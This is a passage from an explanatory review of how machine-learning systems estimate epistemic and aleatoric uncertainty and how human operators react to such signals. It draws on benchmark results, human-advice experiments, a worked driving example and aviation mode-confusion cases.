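*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* compares epistemic estimates with regret, as well as testing whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. It uses images that many people have labelled. If 45 out of 50 people call a picture a cat, the paper takes the true probability to be 90%, which makes it possible to calculate the regret of any prediction.

Each method is scored by discarding the images with the highest epistemic estimates first and tracking the average regret of the images that remain. Suppose four images have regrets of 0, 0, 0 and 4 bits. With good estimates, the fourth image is discarded first and the average falls from 1 bit to 0, whereas with bad estimates it is discarded last and the average climbs to 4. The final score is 0 for a perfect order, 1 for a random order, and above 1 for an order worse than random.

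The researchers tested 15 methods on eight specialised collections, which included plankton, trees and microscope images. They also tested how well each method could tell the images in one collection from those in the others, where guessing would score 0.5. These are the averages for some of the methods, with networks trained on the full range of people's labels:

| Method | Detecting unfamiliar images (higher is better) | Ordering images by regret (lower is better) |
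|---|---|---|
| DDU, which measures how rare an image's features are | 0.921 | 0.949 |
| BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights | 0.808 | 0.469 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.790 | 0.513 |
| Evidential network | 0.717 | 0.533 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.500 | 0.511 |

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) was the best of the 15 methods at detecting unfamiliar images but came fourteenth on regret, barely better than a random order. The Bayesian neural network came second on regret, although it could not detect unfamiliar images at all.

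The likely explanation is that DDU measures something that hardly varies in a useful way among familiar images. In the regret test, every image came from the same collection as the training data. Some had rarer features than others, but the network can easily identify a picture of plankton with rare features and consistently get a common one wrong.

The regret test contained no unfamiliar images, so DDU's low rank doesn't show that it would fail in front of an inflatable. The rank also depends on the setting. DDU came ninth when the researchers trained the networks on one label per image, and fifth out of 14 on a different collection of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each.

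It even came first on those photographs when the researchers counted only wrong answers. If the true chance that a picture shows a cat is 90% and the software gives it 55%, the regret under the log loss is 0.42 bits. But a supervisor who sees only the answer "cat" loses nothing, because a better-informed predictor would give the same answer. The ranking of methods by regret therefore depends on whether the supervisor uses the probabilities or only the answer.

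Across all the methods, detecting unfamiliar images and ordering images by regret were largely separate skills. Under the log loss, the rank correlation between the two was at most 0.18 on the small photographs and typically 0.21 on the specialised collections. Under two other losses, one of which counts only wrong answers, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 on the small photographs. On a collection of faces whose ages people had guessed, it was 0.47 to 0.64. Methods that ordered images well by regret usually also ordered them well by expected loss. Under the log loss, the correlation between these two skills was 0.96 on the small photographs and typically 0.81 on the specialised collections. On the faces, it was 0.92.

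Regret and expected loss agreed because most of the loss on many of these images was regret. On the small photographs, regret made up 69% of the loss. As a system learns more, more of its remaining loss is noise, and regret and expected loss agree less. In a typical specialised collection, training on the full range of labels instead of one label per image reduced regret's share of the loss from 59% to 37%. In one collection of tree pictures, the correlation between the two rankings of methods dropped from 0.98 to 0.25. The choice between an epistemic and a total signal may therefore matter more for a well-trained system than for a poor one.

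Two other results should make engineers careful about picking a method by its score. An evidential network ordered the small photographs by regret better than any other method, but it was also one of the least accurate. It came last when the researchers took the size of the regret into account, with six times the ensemble's regret. A supervisor may be better off with a more accurate system and a slightly worse warning signal.

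The other result concerns unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. The researchers mixed drawings, dolls and animals, none of which has a human age to guess, into the face images. The methods scored between 0.48 and 0.68 at detecting them, while a simple classifier trained to do so scored 0.98 using the same features. Some of that difference came from the style of the pictures, but as with the red wines, the information was available and the epistemic estimates reflected little of it.

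Engineers also use epistemic estimates to decide which new examples to collect, but even a perfect measure of regret would not necessarily help them choose well. On the specialised collections, choosing the images with the highest true regret worked worse than choosing them by an ordinary uncertainty score in 79 out of 81 comparisons. A network can be badly wrong about an odd image whose label would do little to improve its predictions on other images.

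### Epistemic estimates and errors in text

Some evidence that epistemic estimates predict errors better than aleatoric ones comes from software that classifies text. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) studies models that first predict a few concepts a person can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food or the service, and then derive the overall rating from those predictions. Five small networks predict each concept, and their disagreement is the epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate comes from a separate part of the model, which learns to predict how often human annotators could not tell.

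In the most accurate version, the epistemic estimate had a rank correlation with errors of 0.30 for restaurant reviews, 0.29 for toxic posts and 0.36 for film reviews. An ordinary ensemble reached about 0.20 on each. These correlations are modest, and for a task with 28 emotions the correlation was only 0.10. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.79 with annotators' uncertainty about the restaurant reviews.

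Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the aleatoric estimate does not track errors, but they report its correlation with errors, about −0.10, only for the film reviews. Those reviews have no record of disagreement between annotators, which is what the aleatoric part of the model was designed to learn from. Their analysis of the restaurant reviews is a more useful test. It divides the reviews into four groups by whether the epistemic and aleatoric estimates were each above or below their medians. The table gives the share of correct ratings in each group. The paper labels these figures as changes in accuracy, but we treat them as accuracies because their average is exactly the model's overall accuracy, 71.6%.

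| | Low aleatoric estimate | High aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic estimate | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| High epistemic estimate | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower when the epistemic estimate was high. If the four groups are equal in size, a person who checked only the reviews with high epistemic estimates would read half of all the reviews and find 69% of the errors.

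Accuracy was seven to nine points higher when the aleatoric estimate was high. In one of the paper's examples, the one-word review "Disappointing," nobody can tell whether the customer means the food or the service, but the overall rating is obviously negative. Uncertainty about part of a problem therefore need not make the final answer less reliable. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend sending such cases to a person because people may legitimately disagree about them. A supervisor who reviewed them to catch mistakes would spend her time on the group where the model was right most often.

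### Confident errors on familiar inputs

Mukherjee and colleagues would leave the group with low values of both estimates to the software, but 21.2% of the ratings in that group were wrong. If the groups are equal in size, this one contains nearly a fifth of all the errors. "Low" here means only below the median, and a stricter limit would probably let fewer errors through. But a stricter limit cannot catch errors that the model is completely confident about.

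An error shared by every member of an ensemble can go undetected by every kind of uncertainty estimate. Suppose all four members give a 1% chance that an object will enter the lane, so the total uncertainty is close to zero and there is no disagreement. If the object looks like thousands of training images, a measure of distance from the training data will be low too. The display would look the same whether the 1% was accurate or the object was certain to enter the lane. If it was certain, the expected loss would be −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, and the estimates would show almost none of it.

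The ensemble members can share a mistake because they all learned from the same wrong labels, or because they all rely on a shortcut that usually works, such as treating anything behind a shop window as harmless. They may all be too simple to represent the situation, which produces the deployment gap. Training more members in the same way would not help, because the new ones would probably make the same mistake. In the driving test, the ensemble of 50 predicted no more of the failures in sunshine than the ensemble of five.

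Detecting these errors requires information from outside the model. A second sensor's readings may conflict with the camera's, or engineers may train a detector such as SAFE on records of past failures to recognise similar cases. The supervisor can also notice the error herself, but only if she is watching, and a low uncertainty reading on the display gives her a reason to look away.

### What this means for the choice of signal

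Disagreement between networks, an epistemic signal, predicted many failures for the simulated cars and the restaurant reviews. The images with many labels provide weaker support for using an epistemic signal. On the small photographs, the aleatoric estimate ranked the images by true regret better than the epistemic estimate did for 13 of the 14 methods, with DDU the exception. The differences were often small, but regret is what an epistemic estimate should capture.

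The results for the ensemble of five networks on those photographs are typical. Again 0 is a perfect order and 1 is a random one:

| What the estimate should predict | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Regret under the log loss | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chance of a wrong answer | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Avoidable part of that chance | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

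The epistemic estimate was especially poor at predicting wrong answers. When the loss counts only wrong answers, this estimate is zero whenever all the ensemble members give the same answer, even if each one gives another answer almost as high a probability. Most of the images therefore get an estimate of zero and can't be ranked against each other. The total estimate includes each member's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement between members.

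These figures support using a single estimate of the chance of error, at least on familiar inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that elaborate methods barely improve on an ordinary classifier at predicting correctness. The case is weaker for unfamiliar inputs, because the regret tests included none and a network that calls a fox a dog with full confidence has a low estimate of total uncertainty. The software would still need to detect unfamiliar inputs and correct the estimate for them.

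Supporters of two separate estimates have a theorem on their side. Suppose a hospital wants its software to keep as many scans as possible while limiting both the average loss on those scans and the average regret. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that the software should pass a scan to a person when the following score is above some threshold:

score = (1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty

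Here λ is a weight between ½ and 1 that depends on how strict the two limits are. If only the loss matters, λ is ½ and the score follows the total uncertainty. If only the regret matters, λ is 1 and the score is the epistemic uncertainty alone. The aleatoric part never gets the larger weight because it contributes only to the loss, while the epistemic part also contributes to the regret.

The weight λ given to epistemic uncertainty can change which case goes to the supervisor. The crossing has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The roped inflatable, which the software gives a 45% chance of entering the lane, has no aleatoric uncertainty and 0.86 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The crossing scores higher when λ is ½ (0.50 against 0.43), but the inflatable scores higher when λ is ¾ (0.65 against 0.25).

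The theorem assumes that the software knows the true values of both uncertainties. With real estimates, combining the two helped very little. In the two collections where expected loss and regret differed clearly, the researchers used hindsight to choose the best possible weights for each method. The combination still typically came only 4% closer to the ideal than the better single estimate in one collection, and 9% closer in the other. In most of the other collections, loss and regret were so similar that one perfect score would have served both purposes, so we cannot tell from those data whether two estimates would be worth having. The theorem also describes a calculation inside the software, which would still give the supervisor one score.

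The text classifier gives another reason for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukherjee and colleagues corrected some of the model's judgements about film reviews, as a supervisor might. Correcting the five concepts with the highest aleatoric estimates raised accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, compared with only 2.1 for the five with the highest epistemic estimates. The researchers suggest that ambiguous concepts often matter most for the final rating, while disagreement between the networks tends to concern rare details. If so, a person can sometimes help most where the model's uncertainty is aleatoric, contrary to the argument from regret. But the corrections came from a language model's annotations, and a human supervisor who finds a review ambiguous would not have the right answer available.

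## How people respond when told the kind of uncertainty

Showing a supervisor both kinds of uncertainty helps only if she reacts differently to each. Psychologists have good evidence that people distinguish the two in everyday speech and judgement. But when researchers told people which kind of uncertainty lay behind a program's advice, the reactions were much less consistent.

### How people talk and think about the two kinds

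*Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) opens with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. Obama described the evidence that bin Laden was there as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either there or not, so this uncertainty was epistemic. The raid could also fail by chance, for instance through a mechanical fault, and that uncertainty was mainly aleatoric. Fox and Ülkümen argue that when uncertainty is epistemic, people focus on the single case and look for facts that would settle it, whereas when it is aleatoric, they treat the case as one of many similar ones and ask how often each outcome occurs.

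Even young children seem to make this distinction. Fox and Ülkümen describe a 2006 experiment in which children aged four to six could place trays under an orange door, a green door or both to catch a block of one colour or the other. Before the experimenter had drawn the block from a bag, most children put a tray under each door. Once the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one door, as if guessing at a fact.

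Adults use different words for the two kinds of uncertainty. "I am 70% sure" suggests a gap in the speaker's knowledge, while "there is a 70% chance" suggests an outcome that could go either way. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, collected 965 such statements from two years of the *New York Times*. Speakers used words like "chance" and "likely" in 71% of statements about the future but 45% of those about the past. In a separate experiment, participants read pairs of statements such as "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and "I think there is a 70% chance I'll win". They then decided which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about all the players' skill. On average, they gave the predicted answer for 7.8 out of 10 such pairs, where guessing would give five.

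The wording also affects which evidence people use. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap the day before. The students knew how often Tom wore one and had either a vague or a clearer impression of having seen him in it. Those who completed "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, and those who completed "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habits. A supervisor might therefore focus on different evidence when a display reads "70% sure" than when it reads "70% chance".

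### A basketball game and a run of games

People also give different probabilities depending on which kind of uncertainty they have in mind. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 75 basketball fans how likely the Chicago Bulls were to beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March. Fans who read only about that game gave the Bulls a 72% chance on average, while those who also read that the teams would meet on 20 February and 3 April gave them 63%. The other dates were no evidence of which team was stronger, but they reminded the fans that results vary from one game to the next.

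Tannenbaum and colleagues describe the general pattern with a formula:

odds = (strength of evidence for one answer / strength of evidence for the other)^k

A higher k means people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% for the same evidence. When people compared the temperatures of two American cities, k was 2.17 for last year's average and 1.53 for a randomly chosen day. Someone who rated one city twice as warm as the other would give it about an 82% chance of having had the higher average last year, but about a 74% chance of being warmer on the random day.

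A single day really is less predictable than a yearly average, so some of that caution is justified. In a further experiment, a hundred students all answered the same questions about the weather after predicting a sequence of Xs and Os. For the sequence, the researchers told half of them to look for a pattern and the other half that the order was random. The students who had looked for a pattern gave more extreme probabilities, with a k of 1.44 against 0.97 for the others. But they did not rate the weather as significantly more knowable, so it is uncertain whether the experiment worked for the reason the researchers had in mind.

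More extreme probability estimates separate likely events from unlikely ones better, but they also tend to be more overconfident. A supervisor who reads the label "unfamiliar object" might likewise become too sure of her own answer, because the label implies that somebody could identify the object even though the software can't.

People can also recognise their ignorance without knowing how to allow for it. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, studied judgements that involve both kinds of uncertainty. Someone estimating house prices in an unfamiliar town, for instance, has to allow for differences between houses and for not knowing the town's average price. Soll and colleagues found that people estimated the real variation roughly correctly but allowed too little for their own lack of knowledge.

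People are often reluctant to bet when they don't know the odds, though. Most would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. A supervisor might therefore be warier of a system that reports ignorance than of one that reports noise. But Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that this preference shrank or disappeared when separate groups each considered only one urn. People may mind ignorance mainly when they can compare it with known odds.

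### Advice on house prices

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when software names the kind of uncertainty in its advice. Participants estimated the price of a house from its bedrooms, bathrooms, living space and the typical household income in the area. They then saw a price range from an AI system and could change their estimate. The researchers simulated the advice to control how uncertain it was.

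They measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the range:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (middle of the AI's range − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. If she first guesses $300,000, the middle of the range is $400,000, and she changes her estimate to $350,000, the weight is 0.5.

In the first experiment, 80 people each priced 12 houses. Half learned that the ranges reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half learned that they reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Both groups had a tutorial and had to pass a test on it. The ranges varied from 3% to 90% either side of the middle, and people relied less on the advice as the range widened.

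Naming the source had no significant effect on reliance (p = 0.95, where a value below 0.05 would count as significant). But the statistical model let the effect of a wider range differ between the groups, so this result compares them only at zero uncertainty, where the label should hardly matter. It is more useful to compare how quickly reliance fell as the range widened. Among people whose first guess was outside the range, reliance fell about one and a half times as steeply in the "knowledge" group. This might reflect greater caution about ignorance, but it could also be chance (p = 0.08), and 40 people per group is a small number for detecting such a difference.

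Whether people's first guess was already inside the AI's range mattered much more. If it was, they moved it much less towards the middle of the range, and the width of the range made little difference. A wide range is more likely to include their first guess, so an uncertain system can seem to confirm their opinion.

In the second experiment, another 80 people each priced 16 apartments. Everyone saw a range for the total uncertainty, and one group also saw epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rated separately as very low, low, high or very high. The average weight of advice was 0.475 without these ratings and 0.446 with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.315).

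Splitting the total did seem to make people reject very uncertain advice more often. When a rating was high or very high, the group that saw the ratings rejected more of the advice than the other group. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) and just short of significant for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and suggest that seeing the sources of uncertainty helped people evaluate the advice more critically. But the other group saw only a price range, with no words such as "very high", so a single verbal rating of the total might have caused just as many rejections.

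Within the group that saw both ratings, the researchers estimated how much each rating lowered the weight of advice, compared with a rating of "very low". These are the results when a person's first guess was outside the AI's range:

| Rating | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

Raising aleatoric uncertainty from "very low" to "low" significantly reduced reliance, while the same increase in epistemic uncertainty did not. The difference between the two reductions was not significant (p = 0.125), so this does not show that people are more sensitive to aleatoric uncertainty. In a simpler comparison that did not account for whether the first guess was inside the range, reliance fell significantly from "very low" to "low" for both kinds. The amount of uncertainty clearly mattered. The average weight given to the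 advice was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high, when people ignored the advice completely in at least half of the responses.

Holstein and colleagues suggest that designers might show only epistemic uncertainty in some settings, such as when diagnostic software is applied to a rare disease, so that clinicians notice the gap in its knowledge and consult someone else. The idea is reasonable, but its experimental support is the trend in the first experiment, which could have been due to chance.

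### Advice on insurance costs

A larger experiment found a clear difference in the opposite direction from that trend. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, had 240 people predict health insurance costs with the help of an AI system. People relied on the system less when it reported either kind of uncertainty than when it reported none, but reporting uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced reliance more than reporting uncertainty from the system's limited knowledge. People were also modestly more satisfied with the system, and found it more useful, when it reported either kind.

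The amount of uncertainty mattered here too. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier account of a two-stage experiment with the same task and number of participants, reported that high uncertainty of either kind lowered trust, while low uncertainty raised it above the level for predictions shown without an uncertainty estimate. People who see no estimate may assume that a prediction is less reliable than it is.

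The simplest explanation for the two groups' different results is sample size. Holstein and colleagues may have had too few participants to detect a real difference, and with so few, a chance trend could easily point the wrong way. Another possible explanation is that Asrzad and colleagues included predictions with no uncertainty information, while everyone in the house-price experiments saw a range.

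The tasks may also have mattered. A person's medical bills depend partly on accidents and illnesses that nobody can foresee, whereas an estate agent might be able to say what a house is worth. People who think an outcome is random may consider any prediction of it nearly useless. This would fit the basketball experiment, in which fans gave less weight to the teams' strengths after being reminded of chance. The wording is another possible explanation, since "data uncertainty" could suggest faulty data to someone who has forgotten the tutorial.

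The dislike of betting on unknown odds does not explain the results well. It should make people more cautious about ignorance than about noise, but Asrzad and colleagues found that people were less cautious about ignorance. In the house-price experiments, any extra caution about ignorance appeared when people saw only one kind of uncertainty and vanished when they could compare the two, which is the reverse of what Fox and Tversky found with their urns.

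### How much people should discount advice

Neither result tells us which reaction is better, but the argument from regret suggests a standard. Suppose a person and an AI system both try to estimate the average price of houses with the same features, and their errors are independent. The weight of advice that gives the smallest expected squared error is

best weight = h² / (h² + e²)

where h is the typical size of the person's error about the average price and e is the typical size of the AI's. The noise in individual prices does not appear in the formula because it affects her estimate and the AI's equally. If her own error is typically $60,000, the best weights are:

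| AI's typical error about the average | Typical variation between similar houses | Best weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 0.9 |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | 0.9 |
| $60,000 | $20,000 | 0.5 |

By this standard, people should discount advice when the system lacks knowledge, but not when prices are noisy. Holstein and colleagues' participants discounted it about equally in both cases, and Asrzad and colleagues' participants discounted it more when prices were noisy. The equal reaction is notable because Holstein and colleagues' second experiment used simulated advice that was further from the true price when epistemic uncertainty was high. The epistemic rating was therefore the better warning of a bad estimate.

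The standard does not apply if the person has information that the system lacks. For instance, a buyer who has seen damp in the cellar is right to distrust a noisy estimate based on the number of bedrooms. People who price an unfamiliar house from four facts rarely have such information.

### Relying less and deciding better

The weight of advice measures how far people move, not whether they end up closer to the truth. If the house was worth $310,000, the person who moved from $300,000 to $350,000 made her estimate worse. The measure also gives a low score to someone who already nearly agreed with the AI and saw no reason to move. Holstein and colleagues excluded answers that moved away from the advice because they thought these were probably random, although some may have come from people who distrusted it. They acknowledge that they did not examine whether people's reliance was appropriate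 or improved their decisions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with 240 participants, measures whether the final decision is correct, which is closer to what a supervisor's employer would care about. In a yes-or-no task, a person is right if she accepts correct advice or overrides incorrect advice, and wrong otherwise. The experiment divided the AI's advice by the type of input behind it, not by the kind of uncertainty, but researchers could use the same measure for either.

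Measures of reliance and decision quality can easily conflict. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a warning makes the supervisor override 20 more pieces of advice, chosen no better than at random. She corrects about four mistakes and introduces about 16. Her lower reliance might look like healthy caution, but her decisions are worse.

Experiments with a single uncertainty signal show that this problem occurs in practice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less willing to accept advice, but no more accurate. It also describes a case in which showing people the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions because they struggled with the same problems as the AI. In the terms used earlier, the supervisor's own regret was too high for a handover to help.

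Lower reliance sometimes comes with better decisions, but researchers have to measure the decisions to find out. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often, and Holstein and colleagues note that participants' performance improved. Laura Marusich and colleagues likewise found in 2023 that uncertainty information improved people's decisions in three experiments.

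Experience with a system may eventually matter more than any label. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, who found that whether people accepted a system's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the confidence it stated. A supervisor who works with the same system for months has far more chances to observe its accuracy than somebody who prices 16 apartments.

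### Training and time pressure

The house-price experiments probably gave people a better chance to understand the two kinds of uncertainty than most workplaces would. In the second experiment, participants completed a four-part tutorial, with a test after each part, and could return to the tutorial at any time. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a test twice. The median session lasted 25.5 minutes, so participants had time to think about each estimate. They still reacted to the two kinds in much the same way. A driver with seven seconds to take over seems less likely to use the distinction, unless practice has made her response automatic.

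However, participants had little reason to react differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, because they could only move a number towards the advice or leave it unchanged. The experiment therefore could not test the main argument for showing both kinds, which is that they call for different actions, such as slowing down or taking over.

The participants also needed no expertise. Holstein and colleagues recruited theirs online and did not measure how much they knew about house prices, so trained operators might respond differently. In *Navigating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in AI-Driven Decisions* (2024), Asrzad, Tripathi and Li had proposed studying how people with different levels of one sort of expertise, machine-learning knowledge, handle the two kinds of uncertainty.

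No one appears to have published an experiment that trained operators to respond differently to noise and ignorance and then tested them under time pressure. The driving-simulator studies had time pressure but only one signal, and the delivery-robot study had two ratings but only let people approve or cancel a trip.

Engineers nevertheless recommend training. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), on software to help operators respond to gas leaks, advises involving operators in development from the start. If that is impractical, it recommends training them to interpret the uncertainty estimates or having the software flag its most uncertain predictions as potentially unreliable. When uncertainty is high, it recommends that operators trigger a safety barrier instead of waiting. Operators can follow that rule without knowing which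 kind of uncertainty caused the warning, as long as an unnecessary shutdown costs much less than an explosion.

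## How a merged or mislabelled signal misleads an operator

Even if people react to noise and ignorance in much the same way, merging the two in one signal or mistaking one for the other can do harm. An operator, as accident investigators usually call the supervisor of a vehicle, also learns what a signal means from weeks of using it. If the signal mixes noise with ignorance, she may overlook a growing danger or blame it on the weather. A wrong label can make her slow down when she should take over, and a low uncertainty reading can make her trust a system that is about to fail.

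### An invented road

An invented example shows how often each mistake could arise. A car drives 1,000 road segments while its operator watches. On 900 ordinary segments, it fails 0.1% of the time. On 90 segments, rain or glare makes the sensor data noisy, but the car has learned from many similar segments and fails 2% of the time. The other 10 are unlike anything in its training data, and there it fails 30% of the time. The expected number of failures is

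900 × 0.1% + 90 × 2% + 10 × 30% = 0.9 + 1.8 + 3 = 5.7

An alarm based on total uncertainty sounds on every noisy or unfamiliar segment, while a clean epistemic alarm sounds only on the unfamiliar ones. An entangled epistemic alarm also sounds on half of the noisy segments because it partly responds to noise, as many real estimators do.

| Alarm | Times it sounds | Failures caught, out of 5.7 | Alarms per failure caught |
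|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 100 | 4.8 | 21 |
| Clean epistemic | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Entangled epistemic | 55 | 3.9 | 14 |

Suppose, as before, that a failure is a loss of 1,000 and a takeover is a loss of 20, and that the operator prevents failures by taking over at every alarm. The expected loss is then 2,900 with any of the three alarms. The failure rate on noisy segments is 2%, so taking over on one avoids an expected loss of 20, the same as the loss from the takeover. The number of noisy segments that set off the alarm therefore doesn't affect the total.

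The alarms differ once that rate changes. If the car fails on 10% of the noisy segments, the expected number of failures rises to 12.9:

| Alarm | Failures caught, out of 12.9 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 12 | 2,900 |
| Clean epistemic | 3 | 10,100 |
| Entangled epistemic | 7.5 | 6,500 |

The clean epistemic alarm still detects every unfamiliar segment, but it now misses more than three quarters of the failures. The entangled alarm does better only because noise sets it off. If the car failed on just 0.5% of the noisy segments, the clean epistemic alarm would have the lowest expected loss of the three, at 1,550.

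These losses are for an operator who keeps responding to every alarm. At the original 2% rate, about 95 of the 100 alarms based on total uncertainty occur on segments where the car would not have failed. If she responds to fewer than five in eight of the 100 alarms, she prevents fewer failures than she would by always responding to an alarm based on epistemic uncertainty alone.

### Noise hides a rise in ignorance

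Suppose roadworks turn ten of the ordinary segments into unfamiliar ones. The expected number of failures rises from 5.7 to 8.7, but the alarm based on total uncertainty sounds only 110 times instead of 100. A slightly wetter week could add as many alarms, so the operator and her employer would have little reason to suspect that the car was now driving on roads it had not learned. An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty alone would sound twice as often.

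Experiments support only the part of this argument about the signal. In Depeweg and colleagues' artificial problem, noise hid the rise in total uncertainty where data were scarce. No one appears to have tested whether operators overlook such a rise, or whether a separate epistemic signal would help them notice it.

### The operator learns that the signal means bad weather

When the alarm is based on total uncertainty, 90 of every 100 alarms occur on noisy segments. About one operator in three would hear her first ten alarms only in rain or glare, and would reasonably conclude that the alarm means bad weather.

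When the alarm then sounds beside an unfamiliar object on a wet road, she may assume that the chance of failure is the usual 2%, when it is actually 30%. The alarm sounded when it should, but she has learned from experience to expect the less dangerous of its two causes.

This error is still hypothetical. In the heartbeat study, the display followed the thickness of the fog, so drivers could easily have learned to associate the two. To test for the error, the researchers would have had to then show drivers a high reading caused by something unfamiliar in clear weather, and they did not.

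### A novel situation is reported as noise

A display that names the kind of uncertainty is meant to prevent that misreading, but its label can be wrong. Suppose it shows "poor visibility" on an unfamiliar segment, and the operator slows down. If slowing down adds a loss of 5 and prevents a fifth of the failures, the chance of failure falls from 30% to 24%, and the expected loss is 5 + 240 = 245, compared with 20 for taking over.

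A wrong label may be worse than no label, because an operator who hears an unexplained alarm might at least look for the cause. The closest experimental evidence comes from aviation, where Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft and varied whether its information was accurate. Accurate information helped the pilots handle the ice, but with inaccurate information they did worse than with no aid, especially when the icing conditions were unfamiliar.

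Some pilots had a status display, which describes the situation, and others had a command display, which recommends an action. Inaccurate information did more harm on the command display, so Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This is a reason for caution about replacing two uncertainty gauges with an instruction such as "Slow down". If the software mislabels ignorance as noise, or noise as ignorance, the operator may do better with a description she can check against what she sees. But the aid gave information about ice, not about its own uncertainty, so the experiment supports the argument about wrong labels only by analogy.

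### A low reading is taken as proof of competence

The clean epistemic alarm stays silent on 990 of the 1,000 segments. This correctly indicates that the car has learned from similar roads, but the operator may take it to mean that the car will handle the segment. If noisy segments have a 10% failure rate, 9.9 of the 12.9 expected failures occur on segments where the alarm is silent. An alarm based on total uncertainty can also be silent before a failure, for instance when the car is confident but wrong about something that looks familiar.

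The wording of a display can encourage this error. Cancro and colleagues note that researchers use "confidence" for different quantities. In one study it meant how often the system had been right in the past, and in another how closely the current case matched the training data. If a display uses "90% confidence" to describe the match to the training data, an operator who thinks it means the system has been right 90% of the time could expect far fewer mistakes than the system will make.

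Of the four errors, this one has the most experimental support, though that support is indirect. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully than they should. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control, and people detect failures less well when the machine rarely fails. The people in these studies were responding to the machine's good record rather than to a low uncertainty reading.

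The simulator study with seven uncertainty bars comes a little closer, because drivers who saw the bars seemed to rely on them to decide when to look at the road. But it did not test what would have happened if the bars had stayed low before a failure.

### Mode confusion

Aviation researchers have long studied a similar problem, mode confusion, in which an operator's picture of the automation departs from its real state. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, describe the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The display read "3.3", but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which this meant 3,300 feet per minute. In darkness and poor weather, the pilots could not see the ground, and 87 people died. The reading had two possible meanings, as a merged uncertainty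 signal does, and the pilots assumed the wrong one.

Bredereke and Lankenau treat two conditions as different modes if what the machine might do next differs in ways that matter for safety. By that definition, a car on a road it has learned can count as being in a different mode from a car on a road it has not learned, even though an uncertainty display doesn't switch the car between engineer-designed modes.

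They list four causes of mode confusion. The operator can have wrong knowledge of the machine, simplify that knowledge wrongly, fail to observe what the machine is doing, or lose track of it through a lapse of memory or reasoning. The errors with uncertainty signals fit the first three causes roughly as follows:

| Operator's error | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Misses a rise in ignorance | Wrong observation, because the display doesn't show the change |
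| Reads a novel situation as bad weather | Wrong simplification, because she treats two conditions as one |
| Slows down when the display calls a novel situation noise | Wrong observation, because the display names the wrong condition |
| Takes a low reading as proof of competence | Wrong knowledge of what the reading measures |

The operator may not notice her mistake straight away. In a small example by Bredereke and Lankenau, the user's picture of a machine lacks one of the machine's modes. The picture becomes wrong after the second command, but the machine does nothing unexpected until the fourth. An operator who has misread an alarm can likewise watch the car drive normally for a while and feel she was right.

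A merged signal need not confuse an operator who remembers that it has two meanings. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that someone who expects either of two things to happen will not be surprised when one of them does. But they warn that keeping track of several possibilities can quickly exceed a person's mental capacity, and they recommend that the machine indicate which one applies. Their recommendation supports separate signals, provided the software can tell the conditions apart.

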